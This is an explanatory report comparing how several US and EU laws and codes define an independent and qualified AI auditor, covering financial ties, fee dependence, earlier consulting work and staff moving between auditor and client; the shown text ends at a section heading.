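# How AI laws define an independent and qualified auditor

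## The laws, and the ideas needed to read their definitions

In an AI audit, an outside person or organisation examines whether an AI system or the company behind it meets stated requirements. New York City has required such audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The European Union requires them of the largest online platforms, whose recommendation algorithms determine what users see, and from 2028 Illinois will require them of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Each of these laws requires the company to hire an outside auditor, and this report examines whom it may hire.

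Governments license accountants, and the accounting profession has spent decades writing rules about its own conflicts of interest. AI auditing has no comparable profession, so lawmakers have written a new definition of the auditor into each law, and a firm that meets one may fail another. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to meet the Illinois definition at first, because financial auditors and compliance consultants may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence.

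### What "independent" means

Most of the definitions depend on the word "independent", which has a settled meaning in accountancy. The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants, the profession's main global rulebook, divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means that no outside influence is distorting the auditor's judgment. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable and informed outsider who knew of the auditor's ties would not conclude that those ties had compromised the work.

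An auditor can be independent in mind but not in appearance, or the reverse. Someone who owns shares in an AI developer might still judge its safety controls fairly, while someone with no ties to the developer might soften a finding in the hope of winning next year's contract. Buyers and regulators can't observe an auditor's state of mind, so legal definitions rely heavily on ties they can check, such as shareholdings, contracts and dates of employment. The rule that implements the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers both. It requires the auditor to be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment", and it disqualifies anyone with any of three listed kinds of tie, however fair-minded they are.

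The accountancy code also names five threats to independence, and each has a counterpart in AI work.

- Self-interest: the auditor stands to gain or lose with the audited company. An auditing firm holds shares in the developer whose model it examines, or depends on that developer for most of its income.
- Self-review: the auditor examines its own work. A consultancy writes a developer's safety procedures in the spring and audits them in the autumn.
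- Advocacy: the auditor has publicly taken the company's side. A firm testifies to a legislature that a developer's models are safe, and then audits them.
- Familiarity: long or close acquaintance makes the auditor too trusting. The lead auditor spent years on the developer's safety team and now reviews the work of former colleagues.
- Intimidation: the company puts the auditor under pressure. A developer threatens to cut off access to its model, or to give the next contract to a rival, unless the auditor drops a finding.

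American accountants use a slightly longer list of seven threats, set out in the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It adds adverse interest (the auditor and the client are opponents, for instance in a lawsuit) and management participation (the auditor makes decisions for the client), and it calls intimidation "undue influence". The difference matters in California because *AB 1405*, a state law on AI auditors (as published by CalMatters, 2026), lets a licensed accountant satisfy the independence rules by following the AICPA code and the profession's other standards.

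An accountant who finds a threat to their independence assesses how serious it is, then removes the cause, adds a safeguard such as a second reviewer, or declines the work. Statutes tend to be less flexible. Under New York's rule, a listed tie disqualifies the auditor whatever safeguards are in place. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, combines the two approaches. It bars financial interests outright. For any other conflict among the audit staff, it requires the auditor to disclose the conflict in the report and describe the firm's procedures for managing it.

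No law copies out the five threats, so comparing a definition with them helps show what it leaves out. SB 315's express prohibitions all concern money. They would not bar the consultancy that audits its own procedures, although the requirement for an "independent" audit that follows generally accepted auditing standards might. AB 1405 and New York's rule both address self-review directly.

### Audits, evaluations and credentials

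An audit is different from an evaluation, although companies and journalists often use the two words as synonyms. An audit compares conduct with a stated requirement and ends in a conclusion. Under SB 315, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. An evaluation tests the model itself. For example, an external evaluator might measure whether a model gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, or how easily a user can get around its refusals.

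If a developer's safety framework is weak, an audit can find full compliance while an evaluation finds that the model has dangerous abilities. Most audits of AI developers will probably use evaluations as evidence, so a buyer can mistake skill at evaluation for skill at auditing. A firm that is excellent at attacking models may never have examined whether a company follows its own procedures.

Some of the legal labels don't make clear whether an auditor must decide if a tool passes. New York's "bias audit" consists mainly of arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial or ethnic group that the hiring tool selects, then divides each share by that of the most-selected group to get an "impact ratio". In one of the rule's worked examples, the tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84. The employer then publishes a summary of the results.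 The rule sets no minimum ratio, so the auditor never has to declare that the tool passed.

California's other 2026 law, *SB 813* (as reproduced by GovBuddy, 2026), creates "independent verification organisations", or IVOs, and defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, meaning someone who audits the controls that state law requires. But an organisation qualifies as an IVO through its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, which is closer to evaluation, and under a later clause it can register without auditing compliance with state law. The state agency that writes the detailed criteria will have to decide how much of the job is auditing and how much is evaluation.

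Sellers of these services also advertise credentials, and four similar words carry very different weight.

A licence is legal permission to practise. The authority that grants it normally tests competence first and can later revoke the licence, as the California Board of Accountancy does with accountants. Accreditation is an authoritative body's formal confirmation that an organisation is competent to audit or certify others. It often has no legal force of its own, though a law or a customer can require it. Registration adds an applicant to an official list once the applicant has supplied the required information. It does not by itself show that anyone tested the applicant's competence. Designation is an official decision that a particular organisation meets published criteria, which is what SB 813 provides for IVOs.

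AB 1405's registry will have one effect of a licensing system: from 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering. But applicants supply information and pay a fee without sitting an examination, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

### The seven instruments

Seven laws and codes define who may do this work, or would have done so.

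| Instrument | Subject of the audit | Who must obtain it | Binding or voluntary | Status and start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Automated tools for hiring and promotion, checked for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity | Employers and employment agencies that use such a tool in the city | Binding | In force; law effective 1 January 2023, detailed rule 5 July 2023 |
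| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large platforms' and search engines' compliance with the Act, including its duties on recommender systems | The provider, once the European Commission has designated its service as very large | Binding | In force; duties began for the first designated services in August 2023 |
| California SB 1047 | Developers' compliance with safety duties for very large, costly models | Developers of those models | Would have been binding | Governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024; audits would have begun on 1 January 2026 |
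| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Models that pose systemic risk (external evaluation, not a compliance audit) | Signatories with such models, subject to exceptions | Voluntary to sign | Published 10 July 2025; the AI Act duties behind it began on 2 August 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers' compliance with safety and transparency duties | Large frontier developers, every year | Binding | Signed 7 July 2026; audits begin 1 January 2028 |
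| California SB 813 | Risks of AI systems and models, as assessed by a designated IVO | Nobody | Voluntary | Signed 9 September 2026; effective 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Controls, processes or systems necessary for an AI system's compliance with state law | Nobody; the auditor must register | Binding on auditors | Became law 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

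Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for compliance, even if a software vendor built the tool and arranged the audit. An employer may not use the tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. Several employers can share one audit if each has given the auditor its own historical data or has never used the tool before. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed definition of an independent auditor, which took effect in July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

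The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, whether or not they use AI. This comparison includes it because its audits cover recommender algorithms, which are among the most widely used AI systems in the world, and because it has the most comprehensive rules on auditors of the seven laws. Those rules cover fees, earlier services to the audited company, rotation, expertise and professional ethics. Once the Commission has designated a service with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, that service must pay for an audit at least once a year.

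SB 1047, which never became law, would have required developers to retain a third-party auditor every year for an independent audit of compliance if their models cost more than $100 million to train. Illinois's audit clause uses nearly the same wording.

Developers can sign the EU Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign. The Code uses the term "independent external evaluators" for people who test models. An external evaluator under the Code is not necessarily an auditor under the Illinois law.

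According to Latham & Watkins, SB 315 is the first law in the United States to require third-party audits of large AI developers. It covers a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that crosses those thresholds later has 90 days before the duty begins. The audit centres on the developer's published framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

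California has two laws about auditors but no general duty to hire one. SB 813 states that developers do not have to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in the state. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. A developer might still want an audit because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence. AB 1405 regulates those who sell audits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a signal of more to come and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

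California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures to reduce them, but neither law requires an audit.

### The White House commitments

Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors well before 2028. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026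 each company is to hire an external auditor, though the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work. By the same date the company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

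Apparently, nothing specifies who the auditors must be, either. The commitment in Stan's list is only "Hire an external auditor". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications. The article's recommendations should therefore be read with care, but readers can check for themselves whether the accord contains these definitions.

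By Desai's account, the accord refers to outside "auditors or evaluators". If that is right, companies have wide latitude. A company could perhaps satisfy the accord with a round of model testing that leads to no finding on compliance. It could also appoint a firm that helped design the controls under examination. Two companies could therefore both comply with assessments of very different quality.

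A signatory that wants to keep the auditor it chooses has good reason to borrow a definition from elsewhere, and Illinois's is the natural one. All six companies earn far more than $500 million a year, so any of them that trains a model above the computing threshold will need an auditor who meets the SB 315 test in 2028. Checking a candidate against that test in December 2026 would be easier than replacing an ineligible auditor just before the first compulsory audit.

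### Finding the definition that applies

The definition that applies depends on why the company needs the audit. What the auditor calls itself hardly matters, and the location of its office mostly doesn't matter either.

Which definition applies depends on the company being audited. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates or staff for jobs in New York City needs an auditor who meets the Local Law 144 definition. A platform that the Commission has designated as very large needs an auditor who meets Article 37. A developer above both of Illinois's thresholds will need one who meets SB 315, and a signatory of the EU Code with a systemic-risk model needs evaluators who meet the Code's own test. A company outside all of these categories has no duty under any of the seven to hire an auditor, and can set its own standard.

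California then requires a separate check, because whether AB 1405 applies depends on the work, not on the client. From 2029, it applies to audits that assess controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. In a California statute, "state law" ordinarily means California law, so an audit only of compliance with Illinois law would seem to fall outside. An audit that a developer voluntarily commissions to see whether it is meeting SB 53 would seem to fall inside, even though SB 53 requires no audit. Both readings are inferences from the text, and the agency in charge may adopt regulations that settle the point.

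It also matters which statute a definition comes from and whether the text is the final version. SB 813 and AB 1405 became law on the same day, and both define "AI auditor", but SB 813 names academic institutions and nonprofits, while AB 1405 lists only a person, partnership or corporation. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have started in 2027 and barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law starts two years later and bars the auditor from taking such a job only while working on the audit.

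One audit may have to satisfy several definitions. Suppose that in 2029 a large developer commissions a single report on its compliance with Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53. For the Illinois part, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, nor the developer in the auditor. For the California part, on the reading above, the auditor must have registered, and nobody on its team may have held a job at the developer in the past 12 months with material responsibility for the matters under audit. SB 315 has no such waiting period, but the auditor must pass both tests in full, so the stricter rule governs on each point. If the developer has also signed the EU Code and wants the same firm to test its models, the firm must meet a third definition.

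SB 813 may eventually reduce the duplication. It directs the state agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to let companies reuse reports prepared for substantially similar requirements. However, reusing a report cannot make a firm eligible under a law that disqualifies it. Until the criteria exist, a developer facing several definitions can look for one firm that meets them all or divide the work between firms. Dividing the work will probably cost more, but each firm will have fewer definitions to meet.

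## Checking financial ties

Financial ties are usually the easiest to check, but it is harder to know which ones count. An auditor might own part of the company it audits, or the company might own part of the auditor. The auditor might earn more if the audit result is favorable, or depend on the company for so much of its income that it can't risk a dispute. None of the texts explicitly covers all of these ties.

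| Text | Stakes in the other party | Pay that depends on the result | Reliance on one client's fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 rule | Bars direct and material indirect interests in the employer or vendor | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Digital Services Act | Bars any conflict of interest, including with connected companies | Bars it | No specific rule |
| EU Code | No specific rule | No specific rule | Bars "financial dependence", with no figure |
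| Illinois SB 315 | Bars a financial interest by either party in the other | Bars it | No specific rule |
| California SB 813 | State agency must consider how the IVO manages conflicts | Bars it | No specific rule; market-rate pay allowed |
| California AB 1405 | Bars interests reasonably expected to impair independence | No specific rule | Reasonable audit pay is not a conflict "by itself" |

California's vetoed SB 1047 had no comparable clauses and would have left the independence of auditors to later regulations.

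### What each text forbids

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) disqualifies an auditor with a direct or material indirect financial interest in an employer that seeks to use the hiring tool or in a vendor that developed or distributed it. When several employers share one audit, the auditor therefore has to check its holdings for interests in each employer and the vendor.

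New York's rule bars an auditor from owning part of a vendor, but it doesn't list the reverse case, in which a vendor owns part of the auditor. The ban also applies only "during the bias audit", so an auditor could sell its shares in a vendor the day before starting work and buy them back the day after finishing. Either arrangement might still violate the rule's general requirement of objective and impartial judgment, but someone would have to show that it did.

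New York has no rule on fees, so an employer could promise the auditor a bonus for favorable impact ratios without creating any of the listed ties. The audit is mostly arithmetic, but the auditor has some discretion because it may leave out of the ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In one of the rule's worked examples, the lowest ratio for any combination of sex and race is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, who are 17 of the 2,571 applicants. An auditor who excluded them could report a lowest ratio of 0.806, just above the 0.8 level below which US regulators have traditionally suspected discrimination. The auditor would have to justify the exclusion and publish the group's selection rate, so a careful reader could reconstruct the missing figure, though most job applicants probably wouldn't.

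Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Independent audit*, is broader. It bars conflicts of interest with the platform's provider and with "any legal person connected to that provider", which would normally include a parent or sister company. It also bars fees that depend on the audit's result and requires the audit report to include a declaration of interests.

The platform has to check the auditor's financial ties. According to the recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which supplements Article 37, a provider should review its own past contracts with the auditor, and the auditor's contracts with connected companies, before appointing it. Every consortium member and subcontractor must pass the independence test separately. Under the recitals, providers also should not use contractual incentives to influence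 the auditor's methods, tests or conclusions. A bonus for finishing early doesn't depend on the audit's result, but it could discourage an auditor from following up a suspicious finding, and it would be hard to reconcile with this recital. Recitals guide how an EU law is interpreted but don't create duties of their own. However, the Commission also expects the auditor to attach its contracts to the report, so the regulator should be able to see any unusual payment terms.

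The Illinois General Assembly's bill expressly bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, so a developer that has bought 3% of a testing start-up can't hire it for the annual audit. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The law firm McDermott reads the bill the same way in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, saying that payment for the service is the only financial link the two may have.

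If an auditor turned out to own shares in its client, the state's attorney general could argue that no independent audit had taken place. A developer that fails to have a third party perform an independent audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

AB 1405 puts the duty on the auditor instead. Under the final text, published by CalMatters, a registered auditor must refuse the work if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. An auditor that breaks the rule can lose its registration, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem. AB 1405 does not expressly ban result-based pay. A success fee would probably fail the general test, and the protection for "reasonable compensation" seems unlikely to cover it, but the point is open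 to argument, unlike in Illinois.

SB 813, in the version reproduced by GovBuddy, lets an IVO charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but not on terms that link payment to the results. The reference to market rates is useful because a very high fee may buy the auditor's goodwill, and a very low one may mean that the auditor expects to recover its losses by selling the client something else. But with so few firms doing this work, it may be years before anyone can say what the market rate is. Each IVO must also report every year on any changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

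The EU Code defines an independent external evaluator as someone who has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates, and who is free from the signatory's control when reaching conclusions. SB 813 uses almost the same phrase but omits the word "financial". The Code has no clause on shares or contingent fees. An evaluator who owns a few shares in a developer may not depend on it, and so might satisfy the Code but fail the Illinois test. The reverse might be true of an evaluator who owns no shares but relies on the developer's fees for income.

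### Bright-line rules and open standards

Lawyers call a rule like the Illinois ban a "bright line" because the answer depends on a fact, not on an opinion of how much the fact matters. California's AB 1405 uses an open standard, which requires judging what would reasonably be expected to impair independence. According to a legislative analysis filed with the bill's record at CalMatters, an earlier draft would have barred an auditor with any financial interest in the client other than payment for the audit. The legislature replaced that ban with the present wording.

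A bright-line rule is easy to apply. A buyer can ask for a list of the auditor's holdings and have an answer the same day, and the auditor can't argue its way out of the result. But the rule disqualifies some harmless auditors and misses some compromised ones. A firm that still holds $200 of a developer's shares from a forgotten investment would fail in Illinois, although nobody would expect $200 to affect the audit. If the auditor's founder and the developer's chief executive jointly own a third company, the Illinois ban doesn't seem to apply, because neither the auditor nor the developer has a stake in the other. Yet the founder has an obvious reason to keep the chief executive happy.

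AB 1405 would probably give the more sensible answer in both cases. Its weakness is that auditors are the first to apply the standard to themselves, and they are likely to consider themselves objective. The state agency may investigate a reported violation, but outsiders rarely know enough about an auditor's private business to report one. There are also no decided cases yet, so two honest firms could reach different conclusions about the same relationship.

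The Digital Services Act combines a general ban on conflicts of interest with a few specific prohibitions. It is probably the best drafted of these laws on this point. Buyers under the other laws can get much of the same benefit by applying both kinds of test themselves. They can reject any auditor whom a specific rule excludes, then ask what other relationships the auditor has and write down why each one is acceptable.

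### What counts as a "financial interest" in Illinois

SB 315 doesn't define "financial interest". In accountancy the term usually means a stake, such as shares or a loan. Under the code's rules, it matters whether a holding is direct or indirect and, if indirect, whether it is material. New York copied those qualifications but Illinois did not, so it is unclear how SB 315 applies to several common situations. The readings below are inferences from the text, since no court has considered it.

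**Index funds.** Suppose an auditing firm keeps $1 million of its reserves in a fund that tracks the stock market, and a listed developer makes up 5% of the fund. The firm then has an indirect stake of $50,000 in the developer. If a critical audit cut the developer's share price by 10%, the firm would lose $5,000, which is trivial compared with a typical audit fee. New York's rule would almost certainly excuse the holding as immaterial. The Illinois Act, read literally, would not, though a court might borrow the accountants' distinctions because the Act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Until someone settles the point, a firm that wants this work could move its reserves into cash or government bonds.

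If an employee owns the fund, the holding doesn't automatically disqualify the firm. The ban applies to "the third party", meaning the auditor that the developer retains, so an employee's own holding falls under the Act's disclosure rule instead. This distinction doesn't help a sole practitioner, who is the retained auditor.

Suppose the same venture capital fund owns 20% of the auditor and 8% of the developer. Neither company owns any of the other, so the ban doesn't apply on its face. But an unfavorable audit would cost the fund money, and with a 20% stake the fund may well have a seat on the auditor's board. Illinois will have some of the information needed to spot this. From January 2027, a privately held developer must give the state a list of everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A listed developer has to name only owners of 50% or more. No provision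 requires the auditor to supply a matching list, so a buyer should ask for one.

Corporate groups create a similar gap. The Act's revenue threshold includes a developer's affiliates, but its ban on financial interests doesn't mention them. A loan from the auditor to the developer's sister company would seem to fall outside the Illinois ban, though the European rule on connected companies would probably cover it.

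**Free access to models.** Access that the auditor needs for the audit can't be a disqualifying interest, because the Act requires the developer to provide it. Free computing credits that the auditor uses in the rest of its business are a doubtful case. They probably aren't a financial interest in the accounting sense, because they aren't a stake in the developer's success. But they have a cash value, and if the developer could cancel them after an unwelcome finding, they would resemble payment conditioned on results. An auditor can avoid this problem by paying the normal price for anything it doesn't need for the audit.

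**Grants from shareholders.** Many organisations that evaluate AI are charities, and some wealthy donors to AI safety own shares in AI developers. A cash grant from such a donor doesn't give the charity or the developer a stake in the other, so the Illinois ban doesn't seem to apply, even if the donor supplies most of the charity's budget. The disclosure rule may not cover the grant either, because the donor doesn't work on the audit. If the donor gives shares instead of cash, the charity becomes a shareholder and is ineligible to audit the developer until it sells them. Under AB 1405, both kinds of gift could count as an "other interest or relationship". Evaluators' own policies on these gifts vary.

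Unpaid audit fees are a financial tie that is easy to overlook. Under the accountancy code, when a client leaves a significant part of its fees unpaid for a long time, the auditor must consider whether the debt amounts to a loan. If a developer owes its auditor $800,000 from last year, the auditor has a reason to keep that developer solvent and friendly. A client can remove doubt about the auditor's independence by paying the debt before the next audit starts.

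### An evaluator with one large client

An evaluator with revenue of $5 million a year might earn $2 million of it, or 40%, from one developer. Even if the evaluator owns no shares in the developer and its fee doesn't depend on its findings, losing that client would force it to find new ones quickly or lay off much of its staff.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the accountancy profession's global ethics code. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) sets two thresholds for the share of a firm's total fees that comes from one client whose financial statements it audits. For most clients the threshold is 30%. If a client exceeds it for five years in a row, the firm must determine whether a review of the work by an outside accountant would reduce the threat to its independence to an acceptable level, and must arrange the review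 if so. For "public interest entities", which include listed companies, the threshold is 15%, and the firm must make the same determination after two years, with any review taking place before it issues its opinion. After five years above 15%, the firm must give up the client unless there is a compelling public-interest reason to stay (such as a lack of alternative firms), a regulator or professional body agrees, and an outside accountant reviews each later audit before the firm issues its opinion.

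At 40%, the evaluator is above both thresholds. To reach 30% while keeping the $2 million contract, it would need total revenue of about $6.7 million. To reach 15%, it would need about $13.3 million, so its income from other sources would have to grow from $3 million to about $11.3 million. British rules are stricter still. According to *Fee dependency limits*, from ICAEW, the accountancy institute for England and Wales, a firm should refuse or give up an audit if it expects the client's fees to regularly exceed 15% of its income. For a listed client, the normally acceptable level is no more than 5%.

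None of the AI texts contains a percentage. In New York, the evaluator would have no listed tie, so the only question would be whether it could still exercise impartial judgment. Under the Digital Services Act, a regulator could treat such heavy reliance as a conflict of interest, but there is no set threshold. Illinois expressly allows developers to pay their auditors, so an ordinary fee can't be a prohibited interest, however large. The attorney general would instead have to argue that a firm in this position isn't performing an "independent" audit. SB 813 leaves the matter to the agency, which could adopt a threshold when it writes its criteria.

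The safe harbour in AB 1405 covers only reasonable compensation for a covered AI audit. It doesn't protect any part of the $2 million that pays for consulting or product testing. Even pay for the audit is protected only "by itself", so the agency could consider it along with other facts, such as a contract that the developer can cancel at a week's notice.

The EU Code's ban on financial dependence fits the example best. An organisation that would have to lay off staff if one client left is, in the ordinary sense, financially dependent on that client. However, the Code sets no threshold for dependence, and a signatory could reply that an evaluator with $3 million of other income would survive losing the client.

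The accountants' thresholds, which lawmakers could copy, don't suit a small market. An auditor whose only clients were six AI developers paying equal fees would earn 16.7% of its income from each, which is over the 15% limit. It would need at least seven such clients to comply, and there may not be many more than seven developers large enough to need an Illinois audit. A strict cap would therefore favour big accounting firms with thousands of other clients over specialists who know the technology. A sensible compromise might be to require auditors to disclose the percentage, require an outside review above 30%, and tighten the limit as the market grows. For now, a buyer can ask for the figure and, if it is high, pay another firm to review the work.

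### When the audited company chooses and pays

The audited company still picks and pays its auditor under all of these rules, which is a conflict of interest. Under the IESBA code, this fee arrangement by itself creates a self-interest threat and may create an intimidation threat, although users of financial statements generally accept the practice of clients negotiating and paying the fee.

A ban on contingent fees doesn't remove the incentive, because the auditor also hopes for next year's contract. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 a year. If it finds nothing serious, it expects to keep the client for four more years, worth $2 million. If it reports a serious failure, it thinks there is an even chance that the developer will go elsewhere, so reporting the failure costs it $1 million in expected revenue, even though the contract doesn't tie payment to the result. Even if nobody behaves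 corruptly, lenient auditors will end up with most of the work if developers tend to leave strict ones.

The best evidence on how much financial ties matter comes from pollution control. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator, and the plants chose and paid these auditors themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year field experiment that changed how plants obtained these audits.

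The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed several things at once. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee high enough to cover careful measurement. Independent technical staff then repeated the readings at about a fifth of the sites, which is called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also received more money if their readings were accurate.

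Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, while true emissions were typically higher. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements found that about 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Plants responded by cutting their average emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings vary). Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the difference was due to incentives rather than the auditors' character.

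The experiment is strong evidence that payment arrangements can corrupt an audit and that changing them can help. It is weaker evidence about which change to make, because random assignment, central payment and back-checks were introduced together and their effects can't be separated. An AI regulator that copied only the central payment might get much less of the benefit.

The work was also easier to check than an AI audit would be. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and get a number. Two careful auditors may disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its safety framework, because that is partly a matter of judgment. Some parts of an AI audit do allow something like a back-check. A second team could rerun a sample of the model tests, or pull the records for a sample of release decisions and see whether the required approvals exist. Bonuses for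 accuracy would be practical only for those parts. They needn't break the ban on contingent fees, provided they depend on whether the finding holds up and not on whether it favours the company.

### Reputation, pooled fees and state assignment

Defenders of the usual arrangement reply that auditors have reputations to protect. A report is worth buying only if investors, customers and regulators believe it, so a firm that approves an unsafe developer risks losing all its other clients. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002, after the fraud at its client Enron became public, gives this argument some support. But the risk of ruin hadn't made Andersen a good auditor of Enron, and it was punished only because Enron failed so visibly.

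Reputation works best when mistakes come to light and customers want strict auditors. AI safety audits may not meet the first condition, since catastrophes are rare and a careless audit will usually have no visible consequence. The second condition depends on who reads the report. In Gujarat the plants mainly needed to satisfy a regulator, so a reputation for leniency could attract business. AI developers also have to persuade large corporate customers and insurers, some of whom will want an audit that the developer could have failed. Illinois will help by making developers publish redacted reports, which will let outsiders compare audit firms' work. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on reputation alone, because the same auditors in Gujarat behaved differently under the two payment systems even though their reputations were the same.

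Alternatively, developers could pool the fees by paying into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body would use it to pay the auditors at a set rate. IESBA's factors for judging how serious the threat is include whether an independent third party, such as a regulator, sets the fee. Pooling would stop a developer from rewarding a friendly auditor with a higher fee, but a developer that chose its own auditor could still drop a strict one. Pooling would also create a new risk of superficial audits if the body set the rate too low.

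The stronger alternative is for the state to assign the auditor. A lenient report would then no longer help the auditor win next year's contract, and this is closer to what the Gujarat researchers did. The main objection is that few firms are qualified. If only three can do the work and one has a conflict of interest, the state has only two to choose from. A random choice might also send a cybersecurity specialist to a developer whose main risks are biological. Developers would worry about giving their secrets to a firm they hadn't chosen, and the agency in charge could come under political or industry pressure. These are good reasons to match auditors to developers by expertise and to let developers object on stated grounds, but weaker reasons to let developers choose freely.

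Illinois already has part of what it would need to pool audit fees. From 2027, large developers must each pay a share of the cost of administering SB 315, and the state could in principle collect audit fees in the same way. But the Act requires each developer to retain its own auditor, so the legislature would have to amend it first.

A developer that wants a credible audit before then can copy some of the protections by contract. It can have independent board members, rather than the executives whose work is under review, choose the auditor. It can appoint the auditor for three years at a fixed fee and give up the right to cancel because of an adverse finding, so that the auditor has much less reason to worry about renewal until the final year. It can also pay a second firm to repeat a random sample of the tests and report to the board. This would cost more than an ordinary audit, but it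 would give outsiders a reason to believe a favourable result.

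## Checking earlier work and staff who change sides

An auditor with no financial ties to a company may still be unsuitable because it helped to build what it would be auditing. If a consultancy wrote a developer's procedure for approving new models, reporting a fault in that procedure would mean admitting its own mistake to a paying client. However honest it is, the consultancy will also probably overlook the same risks it missed the first time.

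Self-review is hard to avoid in AI because few firms can test an advanced model, and developers already hire those firms for other work. Illinois's law adds to the difficulty. It requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, whenever it releases a new frontier model, to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The annual audit covers compliance with both duties. An evaluator that tested a model before release and then audited the developer would be checking, among other things, whether its own test was the kind the developer had described in its framework.

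People disagree about how small the market is. Opponents of AB 1405, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued in 2025 that AI auditing lacked qualified personnel, according to a Senate committee analysis in the bill's file at CalMatters. Because they opposed regulation, they had a reason to stress the shortage. An earlier analysis in the same file stated that many AI auditing firms already existed, and named Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl. But it attributed their existence largely to New York's hiring law, whose audits involve calculating selection rates. That work is poor preparation for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so the opponents were probably closer to the truth about the most powerful models.

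| Text | The firm's earlier work | Staff who came from the client | Staff who leave for the client | Limit on repeat audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 rule | Excludes anyone involved, now or in the past, in using, developing or distributing the tool | No employment by the employer or vendor during the audit | Same rule | None |
| Digital Services Act | No related non-audit services for 12 months before and after the audit | General ban on conflicts of interest | General ban on conflicts of interest | 10 consecutive years |
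| EU Code | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | No express rule, but the audit must be "independent" | Report must disclose conflicts | Report must disclose conflicts | None |
| California SB 813 | No operational or management dependence | State agency must consider how the IVO manages conflicts | Same rule | None |
| California AB 1405 | No evaluating the auditor's own material work, with no time limit | 12-month wait for people who had a material role | No seeking or taking a job during the audit | None |

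### Earlier work by the firm

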